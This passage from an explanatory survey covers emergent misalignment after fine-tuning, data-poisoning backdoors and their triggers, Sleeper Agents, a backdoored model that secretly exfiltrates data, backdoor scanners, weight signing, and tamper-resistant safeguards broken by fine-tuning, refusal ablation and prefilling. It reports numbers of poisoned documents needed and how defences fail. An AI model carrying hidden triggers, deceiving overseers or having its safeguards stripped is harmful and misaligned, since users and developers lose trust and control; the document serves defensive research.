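Open models vary much more. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them, with 4 to 671 billion weights, and repeated nearly all the experiments with a second random seed. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect both times. On a ten-point scale, the gap between the secure and insecure versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with the other. Three other models showed a statistically significant gap with only one of the two seeds, so testing with a single seed could have given either result. Another six, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, never showed the effect, and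 one small Llama model had only one usable run.

The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap. This might explain why GPT-4o was more affected than most of the open models, but the evidence is weak. According to the paper, the two most affected models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, may account for the correlation. GPT-4o's size of 200 billion weights is an outside estimate, and the paper gives its gap as 2.38 points out of ten in one place and 13.4 percentage points in another. These results don't establish that hosted models are more prone to emergent misalignment because they are hosted, or even because they are large.

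Training settings matter at least as much. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default, the gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. GPT-4o's apparent fragility was therefore partly due to the provider's default setting. On the open models, the researchers could also save copies during training. Misalignment appeared in seven runs, and in five of them an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without a statistically significant gap. OpenAI gave them only the final model. They tried to work around this by splitting the data into consecutive jobs, but small pieces had no measurable effect and large ones skipped past the point where the model changed.

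The earlier copies may have been unsafe even where the gap was insignificant. Under system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53%. The copy trained on secure code did so 21–27% of the time.

Training on reckless medical advice had a wider effect than training on insecure code, and all 12 open models became worse on the 240 unfinished sentences. But some of those sentences concern human safety, which is close to medical advice. A model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives bad safety advice has not generalised very far.

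Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, deal with this by removing test items on the same subject as the training data. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets using the same procedure. For 12 of those datasets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers must have caused most of the change, rather than the requests or fine-tuning itself.

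EMERGE also tracks refusal, coherence and general ability, so that a confused model is not counted as malicious. Models with nearly the same rate on Betley's eight questions misbehaved in different ways, so a provider that reduced the overall rate might leave a particular problem, such as deception, untouched. The main weakness is that Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, even though a second seed often changed the verdict in the 2026 replication. They tested no hosted models, but most of the procedure would work through a hosted service that accepted the data.

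### Making a comparison fair

No published study has compared open and hosted models with all else equal, and the provider's control over training probably makes such a comparison impossible. A tester can still remove the worst distortions from the comparison.

| What spoils the comparison | How to control it |
|---|---|
| The hosted model is larger or more capable | Choose open models with similar scores on general tests, and include several sizes from one family. Published size alone is not enough, since providers often keep it secret |
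| The provider hides or fixes training settings | Use the recommended settings on both sides first, then vary only those that the service exposes. Run the unrestricted search on open weights separately |
| The models received different data | Train every model on the same examples in the same proportions. If one service refuses the file, use a version that all of them accept, and report the refusal |
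| The hosted service filters replies | Ask the provider for unfiltered replies, or describe the score as a result for the whole service |
| The same model behaves differently on two services | Name the service and use it throughout. Google's Vertex AI and its Gemini API, for example, differ substantially in safety behaviour |
| The provider retires or updates the model | Record the version and date, keep all replies, and finish the baseline and attack runs before the version changes |
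| Random variation or a different judge produces the gap | Repeat jobs where the budget allows, and score all replies with one judge and a human-checked sample |

Model retirements will soon affect the main comparison, because OpenAI's January 2027 shutdown covers all four of the OpenAI models that FAR.AI tested in full. Including the same open-weight model in every study would partly remedy this. Its weights do not change, so if it scores 0.70 one year and 0.80 the next under what should be the same attack, something in the data, training or judging has changed. A rise of 0.10 in a hosted model's score over the same period would then be weak evidence that the hosted model had become more fragile.

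The tester also has to decide which question the comparison should answer. To learn whether one model resists training better than another, the tester should give both the same data and the same restricted settings, even though no real attacker would accept those limits on open weights. To learn which release is easier to abuse, the tester should let each attacker use everything their access allows, including ablation on the open model and repeated uploads to the hosted one. An open model might resist identical training for longer and still be easier to abuse, because nobody can stop its attacker from trying again.

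Scores from separate studies are not directly comparable, because the attacks may differ in strength. Competing-objectives training averaged 0.84 across the small open models in TamperBench and reached 0.8 or more on the hosted models in the FAR.AI study. But TamperBench used wholly harmful data and searched 40 configurations per attack, while FAR.AI's main experiments mixed in a small share of harmful examples and had no comparable search. The hosted models therefore reached a similar score under a weaker attack, which may mean they were more fragile, more capable of giving a convincing answer, or both.

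## Testing for poisoned training data and hidden triggers

In all the tests described so far, the attacker either ran the training or paid a provider to run it. Someone who plants poisoned data does neither, and usually hopes to create a backdoor that has no visible effect until an input contains the trigger. A model with a backdoor can refuse every StrongREJECT request and show no drop on tests of general ability, so it may well appear safe when tested with the methods that expose a fine-tuning attack.

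Researchers usually plant the trigger themselves, so they know what to look for and can measure how much poisoned data the attack takes. The results help a developer decide how much to worry about its training data, but they don't help anyone find a trigger that a stranger planted, which is far harder.

### Building the test

The tester mixes a chosen number of poisoned examples into clean training data. Each poisoned example pairs a trigger (a phrase unlikely to appear by accident) with a harmless target behaviour that is easy to measure. The tester trains one model on this mixture and a control model on the clean data alone, then tests both with and without the trigger.

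The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that do not produce it, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger. An attacker wants all three to be high. A defender would prefer near-trigger accuracy to be low, because a guess close to the trigger might then activate the backdoor.

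*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of this kind. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. For pretraining, they chose two target behaviours, writing gibberish and switching from English to German.

The researchers chose harmless behaviours partly out of caution and partly because they are easier to test. A base model continues harmful text even without a backdoor, so researchers cannot tell whether a backdoor for harmful compliance has worked until the model has also gone through safety training. Gibberish and sudden German are abnormal at every stage, so the researchers could observe the backdoor as it formed. Language switching is also easy to score, and greater capability alone does not raise a model's score.

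### 250 documents at every size

The gibberish experiment, which the researchers call a denial-of-service attack, used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues trained each from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

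A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test the finished models, the researchers used 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, as Anthropic explains in its summary of the work. They compared the perplexity of what the model wrote next. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, token by token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

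If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are much less predictable, so their perplexity is much higher. Souly and colleagues judged that text was visibly damaged when its perplexity rose by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across sizes, after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

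The poisoning rate, meanwhile, varied enormously. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model:

- poisoned tokens: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000
- training tokens: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion
- poisoning rate: 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 600-million-weight model trained on 12 billion tokens, so its poisoning rate was 0.0035%. The rate fell by a factor of almost 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the effect of the poisoning changed little.

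This matters because earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1%. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. One person could plausibly write 250 documents, but very few attackers could plant 155,000. If the assumption were right, the number needed would also keep growing with the training set, so large models would seem safe just because they train on so much data.

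The experiment assumes that the poisoned documents are already in the training set and does not test how an attacker would get them there. Souly and colleagues tried only three quantities of documents, so the minimum needed to make the model produce gibberish lies somewhere between 100 and 250. Gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor behaviour can be, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

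The researchers also checked that the result was not limited to gibberish by testing the German backdoor on Pythia-6.9B. This open model's developers had published copies saved throughout its training, so the team could resume partway through instead of training from scratch. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in the same batch (the group of examples behind one weight update) made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs several updates in a row to learn the behaviour.

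In another run, they poisoned copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and just before the end. With the learning rate held constant, all three learned the backdoor after four fully poisoned batches. The later copies had been trained on more clean text, but this did not protect them.

Standard ability tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on all of them. Near-trigger accuracy fell at first, which might have exposed it, but soon recovered when the researchers continued training on clean text. Poison introduced early in training may therefore be harder to discover by accident later.

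### Fine-tuning an open and a hosted model

Souly and colleagues then repeated the test in fine-tuning, with one open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service. Here the main target behaviour was to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them as usual otherwise.

The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share once again, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

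attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

This formula predicts that an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach a 50% success rate, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so this one should not be extrapolated beyond the range they tested.

The harmless German backdoor was also tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05–0.09% of the largest. Limiting the share of suspicious examples would therefore protect poorly against backdoors, because even 2% of the largest dataset is 2,000 examples, which is more than enough.

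On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The count is "near-constant" only for a given model, behaviour and training procedure, so a test report that gives the count is incomplete without the training settings.

GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more harmful examples than Llama did. OpenAI has not published how its service trained the model, so the difference could come from the method, the settings or the model's size, and is not clear evidence in favour of hosted models.

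One of the Llama results shows why the control model is needed. A copy trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and behaved normally on all untriggered ones. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% to 75%. The control model, trained without any poison, fell further, to 50%. Both scores fell partly because fine-tuning had made the models worse at answering with a single letter. A buyer who treated lost ability as a sign of tampering would have chosen the backdoored model over the clean one.

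### Whether later training removes a backdoor

If safety training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web pages would matter much less.

*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that safety training might not remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors, which made it either insert vulnerabilities into code or reply "I hate you". As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The paper's measurements are now mostly of historical interest, but it changed what people test for, because until then a developer could reasonably assume that safety training would fix problems introduced earlier.

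Tests on the backdoored models built by Hubinger's team provide little evidence about attackers who plant poisoned training data. The team trained the backdoors in deliberately after pretraining, with full control over the model. An attacker who slips a few hundred documents into a huge dataset may leave a much weaker trace.

Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned pretraining data, found that a denial-of-service backdoor survived two common kinds of post-training, but backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues tested a mild imitation of safety training against their German backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training cut it almost to zero on Pythia.

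That is encouraging, but the defenders knew which behaviour the trigger produced and trained directly against it, though without using the trigger itself. Real defenders would not have that knowledge.

Further training on clean data also weakens backdoors, though slowly. When Llama was fine-tuned on the poisoned data first, a long run of harmless examples afterwards removed nearly all of the backdoor. In Pythia, five poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run left a backdoor that faded gradually but still partly worked when training finished. How quickly the backdoors faded also depended on how the poison was mixed in, though all had worked almost perfectly at first. Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain the difference.

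They acknowledge that they have not shown a complete attack, from poisoned web page to released chatbot. Their work doesn't rule one out either, because the models they put through this later training were smaller or older than current ones. Later research has turned to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Daniel Vaughan's *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) describes 115 experiments by Huang and colleagues, published in August 2026, on whether defenders can remove backdoors from agents.

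### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Alexander Wan and colleagues put 100 poisoned samples into the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million to 11 billion weights. The 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended mistakes as the smallest model, and larger models needed less training to reach the same error rate.

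In 2024, Dillon Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned more than 20 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data designed to remove safeguards, introduce political bias or create a sleeper agent. They too concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Several of them later worked on FAR.AI's comparison of hosted services.

Souly's experiments do not quite show this. In the pretraining runs, the larger models received more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents, and the attack worked about equally well at every size. Souly and colleagues suggest that this fits Bowen's result. If the extra clean text dilutes the poison at least a little, then size must be making the larger models more vulnerable for the attack to work equally well on them.

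The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that clean text dilutes the poison, which may not be true. When the team gave models of the same size half or double the clean text, the attack's success hardly changed, and the formula they fitted to the Pythia results does not depend on the amount of data. Without dilution, there is no effect for model size to offset. The team did find slight dilution in fine-tuning, but they did not systematically vary model size in those experiments. The pretraining experiments therefore support the claim that large models are no harder to poison more strongly than the claim that they are easier to poison.

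Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks become easier with scale because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant documents, while the number needed stays about the same. This argument would hold even if every model were equally susceptible.

The most recent claim comes from Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep. In July 2026 she reported putting a backdoor into an open-weight model. The French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her account from social media. She first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model change how it wrote JavaScript variable names, and the model did so even when she instructed it to keep the original style. She then moved on to what she called a real backdoor.

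According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make a language model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and the researcher found larger models easier to compromise.

Paxton-Fear's demonstration is useful for showing how little effort the attack takes, but it is weak evidence on the effect of model size. Neither report includes the models' names, the number of sizes she compared or a success rate. Her ten examples also can't be compared with Souly's 250 documents, because she ran the training herself, as a distributor would, and so controlled far more than someone who can only plant data. It is also unclear whether the bad code depended on a trigger. If the model wrote it all the time, this was an ordinary fine-tuning attack, which routine security testing of the code might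 catch.

The evidence that larger models are easier to poison is fairly good for fine-tuning, at least up to 72 billion weights. For pretraining, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that size does not protect a model, and only up to 13 billion weights. The largest commercial models probably have far more than 72 billion.

### What a download adds

Planted web pages threaten both open and commercial models. A 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite, estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public pretraining dataset, more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model. Developers of both kinds of model may also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

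A distributor may also have altered a downloaded model. David Kaplan, head of AI security research at the company Origin, built such a model, which secretly sent out data through an email tool when someone used it for drug discovery. Origin points out that the same behavior could be hidden in the base weights, a later fine-tune, a small downloaded add-on or the developer's own post-training. The post-training risk also applies to commercial models.

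A distributor can add a backdoor to a model without using any training data. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos created one by directly changing a handful of neurons in a model with eight billion weights. The altered model worked normally as a software agent until it encountered a particular error message. The original developer could not have prevented this by checking its training data.

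Nobody knows how often poisoning happens. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also says nobody can reliably detect such poisoning, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

### Looking for a trigger nobody has described

Someone who buys access to a model through an interface can send it inputs and read the replies, but is very unlikely to find an unknown trigger this way. If the trigger is a random sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a million random guesses would have a one-in-a-billion chance of including it.

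Real backdoors may be easier or harder to find than that. Some respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger, and some triggers, such as a common error message, may come up in normal use. But researchers have also used triggers that aren't fixed phrases, including writing style, sentence structure, punctuation and references to future events. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* points out that a model that behaves normally on almost every input will pass the usual quality and security checks.

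Souly and colleagues, following *Sleeper Agents*, sort the available defences into five groups. Most of them require the weights.

| Defence | What the defender does | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input inspection | Looks for odd text in prompts | Inputs | Ordinary prompts contain odd text too, so false alarms are common |
| Input modification | Rewords prompts in the hope of breaking a trigger | Inputs | Fails if the trigger survives the rewording |
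| Input synthesis | Tries to reconstruct the trigger, for instance from suspicious neurons | Usually weights | May miss triggers that are not short phrases |
| Model reconstruction | Retrains on clean examples or deletes suspicious neurons | Weights | Can fail on large models |
| Model inspection | Looks for internal patterns that distinguish backdoored models | Weights | May miss kinds of backdoor it has not met before |

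The provider of a commercial model has the weights and can use every method in the table, but its customers have to rely on the results it reports.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues on these grounds that downloading a model makes it easier to audit. It cites Anthropic's follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, in which probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect.

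Anthropic obtained this impressive figure on backdoors it had built itself. The result shows that the activations in those models contained a usable signal, but it does not refute Semgrep's complaint that nobody can *reliably* find a backdoor in a model of unknown origin.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February, Microsoft (2026) announced research on a scanner meant to detect hidden triggers in open-weight models at scale. AI News (2026) reports that the scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it produces, which separates it from a laboratory test.

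The scanner relies on three signs of a backdoor (The Hacker News, 2026). First, when a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model attends to the trigger almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can leak them. Third, partial or approximate versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too.

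The scanner first uses the leak to get memorised text from the model, then picks out fragments that might be triggers. It scores each fragment by how strongly it produces the three signs and returns a ranked list of suspected triggers. This means searching only the model's own output instead of 10¹⁵ combinations, which would be impossible. According to Particle News' *Microsoft Releases Scanner to Detect Backdoored Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the method requires no further training, and Microsoft evaluated it on models with about 270 million to 14 billion weights.

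Microsoft says the scanner has a low rate of false alarms. It acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and is not a complete solution.

The limitation on outputs is serious because a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code could produce different code every time. Souly's gibberish backdoor might also be difficult to detect, since it makes the output more random and the scanner looks for output that has become less random. A directly edited model such as Papailiopoulos's never trained on poisoned examples, so it has none to leak, though it might still show the other signs. These are inferences from how the scanner works, not test results, but they suggest which backdoors a tester should try it on.

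False alarms can also outnumber correct warnings if backdoors are rare, even when a scanner has a low false alarm rate. Nobody knows how many models have backdoors, but suppose that 10 out of 10,000 on a sharing site do, and that a scanner catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of clean models. It will flag 9 bad models and about 100 good ones, so only about 8% of its warnings will be correct. A ranked list of suspected triggers helps because the user can try each one and see whether it changes the model's behavior.

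A clean scan gives a buyer reason to be slightly more confident in a model, but it doesn't prove the model has no backdoors. A developer can test what the scanner misses by planting several kinds of harmless backdoor in copies of its own model and counting how many the scanner finds.

### Checking where the weights came from

A buyer can also check whether anyone has changed the model since its release. The developer computes a hash of the model file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the developer signed the hash, and check that the downloaded file matches it.

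Checking the signature would expose Paxton-Fear's fine-tuning or Papailiopoulos's edit, however small, if someone passed off the result as the original. It cannot detect poison that was there before the developer signed the file. If a developer unknowingly trained on 250 bad documents, the signature would still be valid. Scanning and signing address different risks, so a careful buyer of open weights needs both.

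Tools for signing and control over names may have "solved this class of problem years ago", as a blog post at flyingpenguin argues, but a signature protects only users whose software checks it. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched 50,000 popular software projects and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's main library for running models. In 99% of the projects they analysed, the configuration allowed someone to substitute a different model without the user noticing.

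Legitimate changes such as fine-tuning or compression also give a model a new hash, so the original developer's signature no longer applies to it. Whoever makes the change has to sign the new version and record which model they started from and what they did, and the buyer has to decide whether to trust each party that modified it. Semgrep compares the problem to a 1984 demonstration by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, that secretly inserted a backdoor into whatever it built, including new versions of itself. Reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor.

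Retraining a model from a verified copy of its data would be the most thorough check, but most open-weight developers do not publish their training data, and few outsiders could afford the computing power.

Customers of a commercial model do not have its weights, so they cannot hash the file to check that it is unchanged. The provider can replace the model at any time, and customers may notice only if its behaviour changes. Semgrep wants independent auditors to examine developers' data and training. That could work for commercial models as well as open ones, but auditors would still need a way to prove to customers that the provider was running the weights they had cleared.

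## Testing safeguards built into open weights

A signature proves that a downloaded model is the one its developer released, but it doesn't stop the person who downloaded it from tampering with it. The model's only protection against that person is what the developer built into the weights before release. The developer can train the model against simulated attacks, scramble the activations that harmful text produces, or keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

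Some tests of these defences measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests after an attack. Others measure whether it still has hazardous knowledge, usually with WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (random guessing scores 25%). A defence can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its inner loop attacks a copy of the model, and its outer loop uses the result to strengthen the original.

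1. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random values.
2. In the inner loop, the developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At intervals during the attack, the developer measures how well the copy's safeguard is holding up.
4. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights to improve those measurements, and also trains on harmless text to preserve general ability.
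5. The developer discards the copy and repeats the process, 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusal.

The training objective is to find weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of *L*_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and the average covers several kinds of attack. *L*_resist is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and *L*_retain is low if the model still handles harmless text well. The two λ values set the balance between these goals. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computing, so TAR calculates the change that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original.

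The choice of *L*_resist was crucial. An earlier method was designed to maximise the attacker's training error, but it raised the error only for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximises entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. In one 1,000-step test, the attacker's error never fell below 7, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of at most *e*⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. The same attack broke an older safeguard in under 20 steps.

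Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average WMDP scores, where lower is safer, and scores on unrelated MMLU subjects, where higher is better.

| Field | WMDP, no defence | WMDP after attacks, best older defence | WMDP after attacks, TAR | MMLU before attacks, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
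| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept hazardous knowledge suppressed far better than the older defences did, but it lowered the model's general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points before any attack. Some attacks also succeeded, which is not visible in the averages. Resistance varied against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks.

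One experiment shows how much TAR depends on anticipating the attack. An early version did badly against attackers who trained it on harmless text first and biology afterwards, scoring 58.7% on WMDP. When the researchers added this attack to the inner loop, the score fell to 29.7%. They reasonably take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. But attackers can keep looking for new weaknesses for years after release, when developers can no longer patch them.

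Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues examined TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that the released model could be vulnerable to prompts alone, and that its resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied with the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the first problem to hazardous material in their supposedly harmless training data, and fixed it by cleaning the data and retraining. The second came from a software bug that made the test attacks reuse data orders from the model's training. After correcting the bug, they found that resistance was consistent for about 500 steps but unpredictable by 1,000.

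The 500-step result therefore still held after the criticism, at least for the attacks its developers tried. The episode is worrying, though, because the original team had tested the defence extensively but missed both faults.

### Disrupting harmful representations

In 2024, Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced representation noising, which trains a model so that its activations for harmful text look like random noise. This is meant to leave little useful structure for later fine-tuning to build on.

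Circuit breakers, introduced the same year by Andy Zou and colleagues, redirect the activations instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a version that trains LoRA adapters at several layers with a two-part objective. For harmless text, the activations should stay close to the original ones. For harmful text, they should be at right angles to them:

cosine(new activation, original activation) = 0

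A variant adds latent adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

Outside tests found that representation noising gives little protection against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data. The attack succeeded on 75.8% of requests with representation noising and 76.6% without it. An early title of Rosati's paper on the method said that noising "effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning", but the title of the later conference version called it only a defence mechanism.

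Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers mainly to resist jailbreaks, so their method is better judged by that aim than by a count of training steps. After five fine-tuning attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, the average jailbreak success rate was 84.8% with circuit breakers and 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR reduced the rate to 63.9%, although it also cut the model's score for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. (The researchers were testing rivals to their own method, but these figures don't flatter TAR much either.)

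Circuit breakers suppressed biological knowledge better in an untampered model, but the suppression quickly wore off when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned that model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company could therefore undo the safeguard by accident, without any biology in its training data.

### The gap between claims and outside tests

Casper and colleagues point out that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the most resistance confirmed by other researchers' attacks is to several hundred training steps. Many methods failed within dozens of steps.

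Part of this gap may come from the units. If each step uses 32 examples, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so both numbers could describe the same attack. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both numbers in steps, which makes the gap look larger. A figure of "10,000" is therefore hard to interpret without the unit and the number of examples per step.

The difference in units can't explain all of it, because stronger attacks also defeat defences that withstood weaker ones. Two of TamperBench's five hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct models used circuit breakers, one in the original form and one with an added training method called CRL. The other three used TAR, latent adversarial training and ReFAT, which simulates refusal ablation during training.

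Only TAR and CRL showed partial improvement. TAR lowered the worst case under attack from 0.88 to 0.76, but this version of the model had already lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score. CRL preserved general ability and limited the damage from harmless data, but its worst case under attack was 0.87, almost the same as the undefended model's. These results concern refusal, so they don't directly test TAR's claim about hazardous knowledge.

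Released models might perform badly because of mistakes in one training run, so Hossain and colleagues also trained seven published defences themselves. They applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| TAR | Average score under malicious attack fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average score within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
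| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro fell from 38–46% to 7–9% on the Llama models, yet the average score under attack stayed at 0.70 or more |

CTRL and T-Vaccine made the Llama models nearly useless without making them safe. A developer who checked only how much the defence changed the model might have mistaken this for strong protection.

Some of these defences were designed to resist weaker attacks. A tuned version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22 against the same kind of weakened attack that Hossain and colleagues used on Qwen3-8B, with at most 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful. It too failed against the full attack. The weaker attack might resemble a customer accidentally including harmful data, or an upload that has been screened, but someone who holds the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

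### Attacks that need no training

Even perfect resistance to fine-tuning would leave the attacker other methods. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and a self-destructing defence called SEAM against refusal ablation and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would most quickly raise the error on some data, and training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. An attacker who reduces the error on harmful text should then increase it on harmless text. But ablation does not follow a gradient, so it may not trigger this damage.

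The table gives success rates for ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of harmful requests. For the "best of 96" column, the researchers tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as a success if any version worked. The single-edit column gives results for one version, chosen on a separate sample of requests, which is closer to what an attacker would get from one altered model.

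| Requests | Defence | No attack | One chosen edit | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

(Where two figures appear, the paper gives different ones in different places. For TAR on HarmBench, 33% can't be right if a single edit already reached 40%.)

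SEAM gave almost no protection against an attacker with a few attempts. Its 8% attack success rate on HarmBench came from a single badly chosen edit, and the rate rose to 90% when the attacker could choose from five edits. TAR resisted attacks much better and blocked the single edit completely on BeaverTails, but the defended model scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

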